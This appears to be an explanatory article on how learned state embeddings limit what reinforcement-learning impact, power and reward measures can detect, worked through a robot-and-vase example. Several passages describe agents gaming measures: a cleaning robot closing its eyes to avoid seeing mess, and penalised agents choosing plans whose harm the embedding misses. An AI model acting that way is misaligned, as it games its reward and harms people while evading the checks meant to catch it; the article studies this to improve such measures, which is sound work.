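# How learned state embeddings decide what impact, power and reward measures can detect

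## States, embeddings and the measures built on them

In reinforcement learning, a state embedding is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a description of an agent's situation into a short list of numbers. Researchers train such embeddings mainly because agents learn faster from a short list than from raw pixels. The same embeddings are also used to measure how much an agent has changed its surroundings, how much control it has over them, and whether it has done what people wanted. These measures compare one state with another. If they use an embedding to make the comparison, they may miss a difference that the embedding discards, such as whether a vase is intact or broken.

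### A robot, a room and a vase

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent to make a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

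The vase is an old example in this field. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the example to an agent that must get from A to B quickly, with a vase on the shortest route.

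In an even smaller version, a robot crosses a room. Two binary variables describe the state completely: the robot's position p (0 for left, 1 for right) and the vase v (0 for intact, 1 for broken). The robot starts in (0, 0), one of four states, on the left with the vase intact. It can walk straight across, which breaks the vase; walk round the vase; or stand still. A broken vase cannot be mended, its shards do not obstruct the robot, and either route would also take the robot back. Reaching the right side ends the task and earns a reward of 1, less 0.1 if the robot took the longer route.

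The symbol s stands for a state and a for an action. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this room, every such probability is 0 or 1. For example, walking straight across from (0, 0) always leads to (1, 1). The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The reward function R(s, a) gives the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. From the starting state, R is 1 for the straight route and 0.9 for the long one.

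Most tasks last longer than one step, and the agent has to weigh later rewards against earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, does the weighing: a reward that comes k steps later counts for γ^k of its face value. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a worked case. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so there is a mild push towards hurrying. With γ = 0 the agent goes for the immediate reward and nothing else. The value function adds all this up. It is the expected total of discounted future rewards from a state, if the agent follows policy π from there on:

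V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

A close relative, Q(s, a), is the same total when the agent takes action a first.

In the vase room, the best policy is to walk straight across and break the vase, which has a value of 1, against 0.9 for the long way round. The best achievable value is also 1 if the vase was broken before the robot started, so this task's value function does not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). A designer who thought of the vase in advance could make the robot go round it by adding a penalty of more than 0.1 for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a real room holds many different kinds of "vase", from electrical sockets to the paint on the walls, and nobody can list them all. A general measure of change is meant to avoid the need for such a list.

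### Why measures rarely use the raw state

A general measure is easy to compute with four states, but it quickly becomes hard as the number of states grows. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed depends on how easily the agent can get from each state to every other state. That means 2,500 pairs for a grid with 50 states and a billion billion for an environment with a billion states. They say the exact measure is not tractable beyond small grids. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) drew the same contrast between the test grids of earlier work, which have dozens of states, and SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. SafeLife has billions of states, but it is still much simpler than a real kitchen.

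Besides being large, raw descriptions differ in countless ways that nobody cares about. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from the observation that everything an AI does or fails to do has a physical impact, because particles end up in different places and the differences compound. Yet it hardly matters if the US president's atoms sit slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. An argument reviewed in *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) shows that a measure based on displaced mass would rank impacts badly. If an AI's actions unbalanced the Earth very slightly, so that the planets drifted from their present orbits over a billion years, killing every human being would count as trivial by comparison.

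The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a program generates a new maze for each attempt. An agent may receive a bonus for visiting new states almost everywhere it goes, since two states can count as different even if only their wall textures differ. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, describe this as a weakness of methods that count visits. Differences in wording can cause the same problem in text. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, give the example of "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", which describe the same position. A method that counts distinct strings treats them as two states, so it underestimates how likely one state is to follow another.

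So a measure needs some coarser description of the state, and the choice of description affects what it detects. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that penalties on change may be very sensitive to how the state is represented. Their example is a spinning fan. A representation that records only that the fan is on stays constant, while one that records the positions of the blades changes all the time.

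### Embeddings and aliased states

An embedding is computed from an observation, which is what the sensors or the text feed record of the state. An agent walking through a maze may observe only the view in front of it. In SafeLife, the agent observes a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on itself, not the whole board. Many states can produce the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a picture of a door, which could be in any number of places in a building, each requiring a different action.

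An embedding φ maps an observation to a vector of d numbers, and the network that computes it is called an encoder. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines φ more generally as a function of a sequence of observations, since an agent that has just come down the corridor can often tell which door it is looking at. When the observation reveals the whole state, we can write φ(s). The dimension d can be as small as 1, as in the main SafeLife experiments of Turner and colleagues, where the encoder reduced a whole window of cells to a single number.

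An embedding is meant to drop information. Echchahed and Castro describe a self-driving car whose cameras record the colour of the buildings and the species of the roadside trees, along with the traffic lights and pedestrians. A good embedding for driving keeps the information about the lights and pedestrians and drops the building colours and tree species.

Two states are *aliased* when the embedding gives them the same vector, φ(s) = φ(ŝ), or nearly the same one. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) write the state as a pair (x, e). The embedding keeps x and ignores e, so φ(x, e) = φ(x, ê) for every e and ê. For example, an agent at a given spot in a maze can do the same things whether the walls are red or blue, so an embedding of what the agent can do next gives both states the same vector.

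In the second example, an agent stands beside a door, and chance alone determines whether the state is one where the door is locked or one where it is open. The same actions lead to either state, so an embedding of how the agent got there aliases them. An embedding of what the agent can do next distinguishes them, because the agent can go through the door only when it is open. Whether two states are aliased therefore depends on which embedding φ is used.

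Before this idea was used with learned networks, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing each possible world w by a vector V_w of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds would count as equivalent if their vectors matched. They wanted millions or even billions of variables, as varied as possible, so that a powerful AI could not do anything drastic without changing some of them. A learned embedding, by contrast, usually has few numbers, and its training procedure determines what they represent.

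Three embeddings of the vase room cover most of what can happen:

- φ(p, v) = (p, v) keeps everything.
- φ(p, v) = p keeps the position and aliases the intact vase with the broken one.
- φ(p, v) = (p, 0.01v) keeps both variables, but breaking the vase moves the vector by 0.01 and crossing the room moves it by 1.

The last of these, near-aliasing, technically loses no information. But the vase will add very little to a measure that sums distances, and a little noise in the encoder could swamp that contribution.

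An aliased pair is a *blind spot* if the difference between its states matters to people, which can't be determined from the vectors. People usually care whether a vase is broken but not what colour a wall is. The task's reward is also a poor guide to what matters. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of systems that learn to predict their environment, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that a feature's irrelevance to reward is no evidence that it is irrelevant to safety. In the vase room, for example, the reward is the same whether the vase is broken or intact.

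### Four kinds of measure that use embeddings

An *impact measure* quantifies how much an agent has changed the world relative to a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Designers usually subtract it from the reward as a penalty. Turner and colleagues used their encoder's single output as an auxiliary reward, which does not define the agent's task, and penalised any action that changed how much of this reward the agent could later collect.

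A *power measure* quantifies how much an agent can control. The best-known one, empowerment, is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and later states (roughly, how many bits of information the actions can provide about those states). Song and colleagues estimate a version of it for language-model agents by embedding the text these agents read and write.

An *exploration bonus* is an intrinsic reward, one the agent computes for itself, that encourages it to try new things when the task's own reward is rare. Raileanu and Rocktäschel base theirs on the distance between the embeddings of two consecutive states, and they too call this distance impact.

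A *reward model* is a learned function that scores states or outputs in place of a human judge. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes some that score a state by how close its embedding is to the embedding of a goal. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes a common design for language models, in which a single linear layer maps one vector for the whole prompt and answer to a score.

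Impact measures penalize the agent for change, while exploration bonuses reward it. When φ omits the vase, the robot receives neither a simple distance penalty nor a simple bonus for breaking it.

### Where a difference gets lost

When a measure fails to register the broken vase, the embedding is only one suspect.

A state embedding may miss a change because the sensors never recorded it. If a robot's camera points at the far wall, a broken vase and an intact one produce identical images, so no encoder can distinguish them from those images. An agent can also keep information from its own sensors. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and might simply close its eyes.

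The embedding can also drop the shards even when the camera recorded them clearly, as φ(p, v) = p does. Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing this from a failure of the data, because the observations contained the signal and the mapping to the internal state lost it.

The vector may also contain the vase while the measure gives it no weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an AI system that controls a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. Some possible waste products are harmless and others are toxic, and the system may well settle on a reaction that yields little waste, most of it toxic. Adding a full chemical analysis to the state description would change nothing, because the penalty depends only on the waste's mass. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge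 a milder form of the problem in their own measure, which averages over all states equally although people value access to some far more than to others. They suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback.

Each kind of failure needs a different repair. If an observation is missing, the agent needs another sensor or a memory of what it saw earlier. If the encoder dropped a variable, it needs to be trained differently. If the measure lacks a weight for the variable, the measure needs to change but the encoder does not. Wang and colleagues choose the repair by assigning each failure to the earliest stage at which the safety-relevant information went wrong, and they treat everything downstream as the same error propagating. This requires evidence from inside the system because, they note, a collision or a low score at the end of a run cannot by itself establish which stage failed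 first.

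## When a dropped difference is invisible, and when it still shows

A measure can sometimes detect the vase even when the embedding leaves it out, depending on where the embedding enters the calculation. A designer may measure distances between embeddings, use the embedding only to define an auxiliary reward, or train a network to estimate values from the embedding alone.

### Distances between embeddings

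The simplest measure embeds two states and takes the distance d between the vectors:

M(s, s′) = d(φ(s), φ(s′))

If φ aliases the two states exactly, d receives the same vector twice. Any distance function, however elaborate, returns zero for two identical vectors, so M(s, s′) = 0 and the penalty is zero at any weight.

Changing the baseline does not help either. If φ aliases s and ŝ, then d(φ(s), φ(b)) = d(φ(ŝ), φ(b)) for every baseline state b. Lindner and colleagues write impact penalties in the general form

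R(s) − λ·d(s, b)

where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers can choose d and b separately. Whatever they choose, s and ŝ incur the same penalty as long as d reads them only through φ.

The vase room shows how this affects behaviour. The baseline is (0, 0), the room as it would be if the robot stood still, and d is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. The table gives the task reward minus the penalty.

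| Embedding | Straight across (breaks the vase) | Long way round | Stand still | Values of λ that send the robot round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p, v) | 1 − 2λ | 0.9 − λ | 0 | between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| p | 1 − λ | 0.9 − λ | 0 | none |
| (p, 0.01v) | 1 − 1.01λ | 0.9 − λ | 0 | none |

A wide range of weights protects the vase when the penalty uses the full description. When it uses position alone, the straight route scores 0.1 higher than the detour at every weight until λ passes 1, and then the robot does not cross at all, so no choice of λ gets the robot across with the vase intact. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses an algorithm to adjust λ as the agent runs, instead of fixing it, and obtains formal guarantees on how often violations occur. In this room, if the penalty used position alone, such an algorithm could protect the vase only by raising λ until the robot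 stood still.

The embedding (p, 0.01v) does no better. The robot would prefer the long route only if λ were above 10, and at that weight the penalty for crossing the room is at least ten times the task reward. Rescaling each coordinate by its usual range would solve the problem if the encoder were precise. But if its output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, breaking the vase moves the vase coordinate by only a fifth of the typical error, and rescaling enlarges both by the same factor.

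A difference that φ drops can still change the distance later if it affects something φ records. Suppose φ records whether a lamp is on, and water from the broken vase reaches the lamp's plug after ten minutes. The two routes look alike when the vase breaks, but the distance between them grows when the lamp goes out. Krakovna and colleagues detect delayed effects like this with *inaction rollouts*, which run the current state and the baseline forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the results. Because the simulated agent never acts, a rollout shows only the consequences that unfold by themselves. If the breakage matters because of something the agent can no longer do, the rollout will miss it.

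### Auxiliary rewards that read the embedding

Some impact measures compare what the agent could still achieve from each state. Lindner and colleagues give their common form as

d(s, s′) = Σ w_r f(V_r(s′) − V_r(s))

Here V_r(s) is the best value the agent can get from s under an auxiliary reward r, w_r is the weight of that reward, and f might be the absolute value. Suppose r depends only on φ(s), but V_r depends on the whole state because the whole state determines what the agent can reach. This is the case in attainable utility preservation, the method Turner and colleagues applied to SafeLife, where an encoder supplies the reward and a separate network learns the values.

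Even when φ drops the vase, the vase's condition can still affect the values. Suppose the embedding keeps only position, the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step spent on the left, γ is 0.9, and the robot can keep moving after it has crossed. For a robot that stays on the left forever, the value is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the right, it needs one step to get back, so the value there is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the original room, these values are the same whether the vase is intact or broken, so the measure detects no difference.

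Suppose the shards block the way. A robot that has just broken the vase is stuck on the right, and its value drops from 9 to 0. The embedding still gives (1, 0) and (1, 1) the same vector, but the measure detects a difference of 9. With an auxiliary reward for being on the right, the difference would be 0, because the robot could get a value of 10 in both states by staying put.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a simple example of the same effect. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. The embedding merges 2a with 2b but keeps the states that follow them distinct. Action a leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, and from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. The merged state is therefore not enough to predict where action a will lead, unless the agent's previous action is also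 known.

For the difference to stay invisible, the two states must also have matching futures as far as φ is concerned. *Bisimulation* makes this precise. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it for states with rewards, and Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, also allow labels on states. With φ(s) as the label, s and s′ are bisimilar if

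- φ(s) = φ(s′), and
- for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states, P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a).

The definition refers to itself, but a simple procedure finds the groups. It starts by grouping states with the same φ. If some action takes two members of a group to the other groups with different probabilities, the procedure separates them, and it repeats this until no group needs splitting. In the original vase room, it stops immediately with two groups, left and right. If the shards block the way, "go back" takes (1, 0) to the left but leaves (1, 1) on the right, so the first round separates those two states.

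Bisimilar states have the same optimal value under any reward that depends only on φ. This follows from value iteration, which starts with every value at zero and repeatedly replaces each state's value with its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action. In every round, bisimilar states receive the same reward and have the same chances of reaching each group of bisimilar states, so their values stay equal. In the original room, auxiliary rewards computed from position would therefore fail to detect the vase, whether there were one or a thousand of them.

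A value-based measure can also miss a change when the φ-futures differ. Suppose a collision swaps the robot's controls, so that "left" now moves it right and vice versa. The same action now leads to a different position, so the states before and after the collision are not bisimilar. But a robot that knows about the swap can still reach everything it could reach before, and its optimal values stay the same.

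Exact bisimulation is also too strict for practical use, as Ferns and colleagues point out, because a tiny change in one probability is enough to separate two states. If the shards made the trip back fail 1% of the time, the robot's value on the right would be 8.99 instead of 9. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance that adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted cost of turning one state's distribution over next states into the other's. In the form that *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses, this distance bounds the difference in value directly:

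|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

If two states lie close together on a metric built from an auxiliary reward, a penalty based on that reward can barely distinguish them.

### Value estimators that read the embedding

In many agents, the network that estimates values also receives only the embedding. Its estimate has the form V̂(φ(s)), so states with the same embedding get the same estimate even if their futures are very different.

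Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studies methods that sort states into groups and fit one number to each group. With a weighted least-squares fit, that number is the weighted average of the values in the group:

V̂(group) = Σ w(s)V(s) / Σ w(s)

Van Roy relates the choice of weights to temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate towards the latest reward plus the estimate for the next state. In effect, this method weights states by how often the agent visits them.

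In the room where shards block the way, the true values on the right are 9 with the vase intact and 0 with it broken. If the vase was intact in 95% of the training visits, a least-squares fit gives both states 8.55. If it was intact in half of them, both get 4.5. Either way, the estimate doesn't change at the moment the vase breaks.

How people collected the training data can therefore affect what the agent does. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a four-state example. Two of the states offer the same two actions. The first action is worth about 100 in the first state and −35 in the second, but both estimates depend on a single shared weight. When the training data contained these two cases in roughly equal numbers, the agent learned the right action in both states. When the case from the first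 state made up more than about 65% of this data, the agent chose wrongly in both. The shared weight had become so large that the first action looked best in the second state, which inflated the estimate for moving there from the first state.

An estimator can sometimes recover the difference from the action. An action-value estimate Q̂(φ(s), a) has separate entries for walking straight and walking round, even though both routes end at the same vector. Suppose the shards block the way, the auxiliary reward again pays for being on the left, and the robot always tries to come back. The complete run is worth 1 if the robot walks straight and 9.1 if it walks round. An estimator trained on the totals from complete runs can learn this difference, but one trained by temporal-difference learning cannot, because it computes both targets from the same estimate, V̂ for being on the right.

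Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a representation *Q\*-sufficient* for a set of reward functions if any two states it aliases have the same optimal action values under every reward in the set. Sharing values between aliased states is then harmless. A driving embedding that dropped the colour of a traffic light would not be sufficient. In the original vase room, position alone is sufficient for the robot's task, so a sufficient embedding can still drop the vase.

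Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, raise this problem for side-effect methods in general. They note that attainable utility preservation assumes the agent's state representation is good enough to calculate the deviations. Many agents represent only the features their task requires.

### Measuring control in bits

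Power measures based on mutual information have their own version of the factoring argument. The mutual information between X and Y is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Let A be an action and S′ the state it leads to. Then

I(A; φ(S′)) ≤ I(A; S′)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds because anyone who knows S′ can compute φ(S′), which means that the information S′ carries about A splits into two parts:

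I(A; S′) = I(A; φ(S′)) + I(A; S′ | φ(S′))

The second part is what S′ adds once φ(S′) is known. It is the control that the embedding drops, and it cannot be negative. The same inequality holds for empowerment, because the choice of actions that scores highest through φ scores at least as high on the full state, and the best choice for the full state may score higher.

A person starts in the vase room at (0, 0) and has four actions: stay put, stay put and knock the vase over with a broom, walk round the vase, or walk straight through it. Each action leads to a different state. If the person picks each action with equal probability, the final state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the person has 2 bits of control. With φ(p, v) = p, the measure gives 1 bit.

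Now somebody bolts a steel case over the vase. The person can still choose where to stand but can no longer affect the vase, so their true control falls to 1 bit. The measure shows 1 bit both before and after, so an assistant told to preserve the person's measured power would have no reason to object to the case.

Scaling the vase coordinate by 0.01 shrinks distances, but it doesn't by itself reduce mutual information, which depends on whether the states can be told apart. A noiseless (p, 0.01v) therefore keeps both bits. With a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.05, one reading of the vase coordinate carries only about 0.007 bits, so the measure is about 1.007 bits before the case goes on and 1 bit afterwards.

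The inequality guarantees that control measured through φ never exceeds true control at a given moment, but the two can still change in opposite directions. Suppose a person who cannot move controls three ornaments that φ drops, so they have 3 bits of true control and 0 bits of measured control. An assistant takes the ornaments away and lets the person choose which side of the room to stand on. True control falls from 3 bits to 1, while measured control rises from 0 to 1.

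A longer horizon can help, as it did with distances. A person who loses a key can get into fewer rooms. If an embedding drops keys but keeps locations, a measure based on it will still detect the loss when the horizon is long enough for the person to have tried the door.

### How a penalty selects unmeasured harm

When an agent is penalised for measured impact, harm that the embedding drops goes unmeasured, and this can also affect which harm occurs. Suppose two plans each earn a task reward of 10. Plan A does 3 units of harm, all of which the embedding keeps, so its measured impact is 3. Plan B does 8 units, all of which the embedding drops, so its measured impact is 0. With a penalty weight of λ, plan A scores 10 − 3λ and plan B scores 10, so the agent prefers plan B for any positive λ.

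The agent chooses plan B for every positive λ. Without a penalty the plans would tie, and an agent that broke ties at random would do 5.5 units of harm on average. The penalty raises this to 8. If plan B earned only 9, strengthening the penalty would increase the harm, because the agent would choose plan A when λ was below one third and plan B when it was above.

A penalty that misses one kind of harm can still do some good. If the harm that φ keeps and the harm it drops vary independently from plan to plan, choosing plans with little measured harm reduces that harm and leaves the rest at its average. The penalty backfires when plans reduce the measured harm by causing a larger unmeasured one. In the chemical plant example from Lindner and colleagues, the trade is between the mass of the waste and its toxicity. They add that no value of λ solves the problem satisfactorily, because a high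 value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of a toxic release.

An agent that can search more plans is more likely to find one like plan B. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) discusses limiting this search when a reward is wrong, either by keeping the agent's policy close to a base policy or by stopping its training early. Both methods also limit how much useful work the agent can do.

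### Why a measure should not keep everything

One reply is that an embedding is meant to drop information, and that a measure that kept everything would be useless. The vase room supports this. Suppose the full state description also includes 100 specks of dust, each in one of two positions, and air currents from the robot's movement leave each speck in a random position. Crossing the room then changes about 50 dust coordinates on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The average distance from the baseline is 52 for the straight route and 51 for the long one, so the difference between the routes is small compared with the random variation from the dust.

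To make the robot go round the vase, λ must still exceed 0.1, but the long route is worth taking only if λ is below 0.9/51, or about 0.018. No weight satisfies both, so a measure that keeps the dust protects the vase no better than one that omits the vase. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in chaotic environments, where a strong penalty stops the agent from acting and a weak one makes real damage count as little as noise. An exploration bonus has the opposite fault of rewarding the agent for randomness, known as the noisy-television problem.

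A measure can remove some noise without dropping any variables. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions with those under the baseline, instead of comparing two particular outcomes. If draughts would have scattered the dust anyway, each speck is as likely to land in a given place under the agent's actions as under the baseline, so the dust contributes nothing. Similarly, noise that is independent of the action adds no bits to mutual information.

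Neither approach deals with changes that are predictable but trivial. A person who could place each of the 100 specks at will would have 100 bits of control over the dust and 1 over the vase. Chaos can also affect coarser variables. Lindner and colleagues point out that small disturbances can grow until they change the weather, which even a coarse description would record. So the objection is right that a designer has to drop some differences deliberately, but this does not justify ignoring the state of the vase.

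### Which differences to drop, and who decides

An embedding should merge two states only if people would not mind which of them they got, taking into account what could happen later. For example, the colour of a wire may not matter in itself, but it does if an electrician will later rely on it. Q\*-sufficiency formalises this idea if the set of reward functions covers what people care about and not just the agent's task. The set determines which differences the embedding can ignore. If it includes only the reward for the robot's task, the embedding may leave out the vase. Adding a reward for keeping the vase intact prevents this.

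Designers can also require an embedding to keep particular distinctions. Delgrange and colleagues require theirs to preserve labels, so it may merge two states only if they have the same labels. If "vase broken" were a label, φ(p, v) = p would not be allowed. This works only for differences that someone has thought to label. Naiff and Goel accept that any impact measure needs some specification of what is relevant to humans.

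One alternative is to ask the people affected. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes none of the features it is unsure about. If it finds none, it asks a person which of those features it may change. The agent can only ask about features it represents, so one with φ(p, v) = p could never ask about the vase. For agents with limited representations, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose that people change the surroundings instead, which here would mean moving the vase before the robot starts.

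Perhaps nobody deliberately chose what an embedding drops, since the training objective and the data determine most of it. The developers who choose the objective and data may know little about how other people live. Saisubramanian and colleagues recount that a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and sucked it in. The problem became apparent only after the product had reached a region where people sleep on the floor.

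## What different training objectives keep and drop

Training adjusts an encoder to improve a number, the training objective. An encoder tends to keep a variable if keeping it improves that number. If keeping it makes no difference, an encoder that drops the variable can score just as well, and which one training produces depends on the network's size, the data and chance. Reading the objective can therefore show which variables an encoder could drop without scoring worse, but it takes an experiment to find out which ones it has dropped.

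### Rebuilding the image

Reconstruction trains the encoder together with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds the image from the vector. The loss is the squared error summed over all pixels. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty for the information the vector carries, so keeping a variable lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than it raises the penalty.

Training an embedding to reconstruct the image favours whatever fills many pixels. Suppose that, of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image, breaking the vase changes 12 and a different wallpaper changes 2,000, by the same amount each. If the embedding has room for only one of these facts, recording the wallpaper reduces the error about 167 times as much as recording the broken vase. *TaskSense* (2026) criticises Dreamer, a family of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, for the same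 reason. It argues that reconstruction encourages Dreamer's embeddings to preserve information from all over the image, whether or not it matters for control.

Small objects can disappear when a model reconstructs a video. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of how well video models handle basic physics, describes a clip in which a small ball disappears from the video model Cosmos's reconstruction while it is still visible in the original. The authors suspect that this happens because the ball is small, but they call this speculative. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that a variational autoencoder would keep everything an agent needs if its reconstructions were perfect, but might not if they were imperfect.

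### Predicting actions and states

The same researchers also published the founding analysis of what other objectives drop. In 2021 they asked whether an embedding that scores as well as possible on a given objective is always good enough for control. They used two standards. Q\*-sufficiency requires aliased states to have the same optimal action values under each reward, while the looser *π\*-sufficiency* requires only that they have the same optimal policy. The stricter standard was needed because an embedding can be rich enough to express the best policy and still prevent Q-learning, a standard learning method, from finding it. An objective counts as sufficient only if every embedding that maximises it is sufficient.

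They examined three objectives. Write Z for the embedding of state S, and A for the action:

- Inverse dynamics: I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), how much two embeddings reveal about the action the agent took between them.
- State-only prediction: I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), how much the present embedding reveals about a later one.
- Forward prediction: I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), the same for the next step, but with the action known.

Their first proposition is that forward prediction is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. An embedding that maximises this objective predicts the next state as well as the full state description would. The present affects future rewards only through the states that follow, so the embedding predicts total future reward, and hence the action values, equally well.

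Forward prediction may still drop noise that is drawn independently at each step and doesn't affect later states. This is usually harmless, but Rakelly and colleagues note an exception when the reward depends on the action as well as the state. For example, a light might turn red or green at random at each step, with a reward for pressing the button of the same colour. The light doesn't help predict the next state, so the embedding may omit it, and the agent would then have to guess which button to press.

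The second proposition is that state-only prediction is not sufficient. The proof is an example with four states and two actions, which the agent picks at random. States s₀ and s₃ lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so merging them does not make state-only prediction worse. But reaching the rewarded state, s₂, requires a different action from s₀ than from s₃. An agent that plans with the merged states earns 0.5 of a possible 1.0.

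Inverse dynamics also fails, according to the third proposition. In another small example, an embedding merges s₀ with s₁, and every pair of consecutive vectors still identifies the action. But the same action leads from s₀ and s₁ to different states with different rewards, so planning again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0. Requiring the embedding to predict the immediate reward as well does not help if s₀ and s₁ themselves earn the same reward.

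### The catcher game

These proofs show what the objectives permit. To see what trained networks do, Rakelly and colleagues used *catcher*, a simple video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions of random play and trained one encoder on each objective. Then they froze the encoders and trained agents to play using only the encoders' output vectors.

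Agents with the inverse-dynamics features learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. A decoder trained to locate the fruit from these features made large errors. The paddle's movement is enough to infer which way the agent moved, so encoding the fruit doesn't help with the training objective, even though the fruit is central to the game.

In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch anything. A single action sets the gripper, so under random play its current position does not help predict its later one. A decoder given the state-only features could tell whether the gripper was open with only about chance accuracy. Agents trained on these features could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Rakelly and colleagues compare this to a car whose embedding omits whether its headlights are on. Features trained by forward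 prediction kept both the fruit and the gripper, and agents using them did at least as well as agents trained directly on the images.

The result for inverse dynamics is limited because the encoder lost the fruit under deliberate pressure to compress. An encoder can also do well on this objective by keeping the entire image, so the researchers penalised extra information as strongly as they could without making the action harder to predict. The state-only features lost the gripper without any such penalty.

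The researchers also trained agents to predict near-optimal action values from each embedding. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient embeddings, but the policies built on the insufficient ones played worse. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states greatly changed the agents' behaviour. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that an embedding has kept the information needed to choose good actions.

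### Matching rewards and captions

An encoder can also learn from the reward. Reward-based bisimulation trains it to make the distance between two states' vectors match their bisimulation distance, which is computed from the task's reward. The embedding must therefore keep anything that changes present or future rewards. In catcher, this would include both the fruit and the gripper. In the vase room, breaking the vase doesn't change the reward, so the bisimulation distance between the intact and broken states is zero, and training pushes their vectors together. The objectives in the catcher study don't push such states together, but they don't require the encoder to keep every variable either.

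In the survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) arranges methods for learning state embeddings on a spectrum from faithful reconstruction to keeping only what affects value. Kim argues that the best embedding is the one that suits its use, not the one that keeps the most information. This is reasonable for an agent with a known task, but a side-effect measure has to detect effects that nobody included in the reward, which is a reason not to reuse the task's embedding for it.

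General-purpose encoders are often trained on image-text pairs to place an image's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The encoder must keep what distinguishes one caption from another, but it may drop details that people rarely write down. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tested this with linear probes, simple models trained to predict one fact from a frozen embedding. It compared SigLIP, an image-text encoder, with V-JEPA, which learns from video by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts. Probe accuracy was 65.3% with SigLIP and 80.8% with V-JEPA for whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards, 73.5% and 81.2% for speed, and above 97% with both for direction of motion.

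The captions may not be the whole reason, because SigLIP processes single images and V-JEPA processes video. But ViCLIP, which learns from video paired with text, did even worse on the direction of time, at 56.9%.

### Things the agent affects rarely, late or never

A good argument for using inverse-dynamics features in a side-effect measure is that side effects are changes the agent causes, so an embedding of what the agent controls should contain them and leave out the weather. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train a world model with inverse dynamics partly for this reason. In one test, the agent could move a triangle but not rotate it, and the triangle turned at random. A decoder trained afterwards drew a blur averaged over every orientation. When the agent also controlled the rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle. The researchers acknowledge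 that training this way may discard information a later task needs, and call this "a feature rather than a bug".

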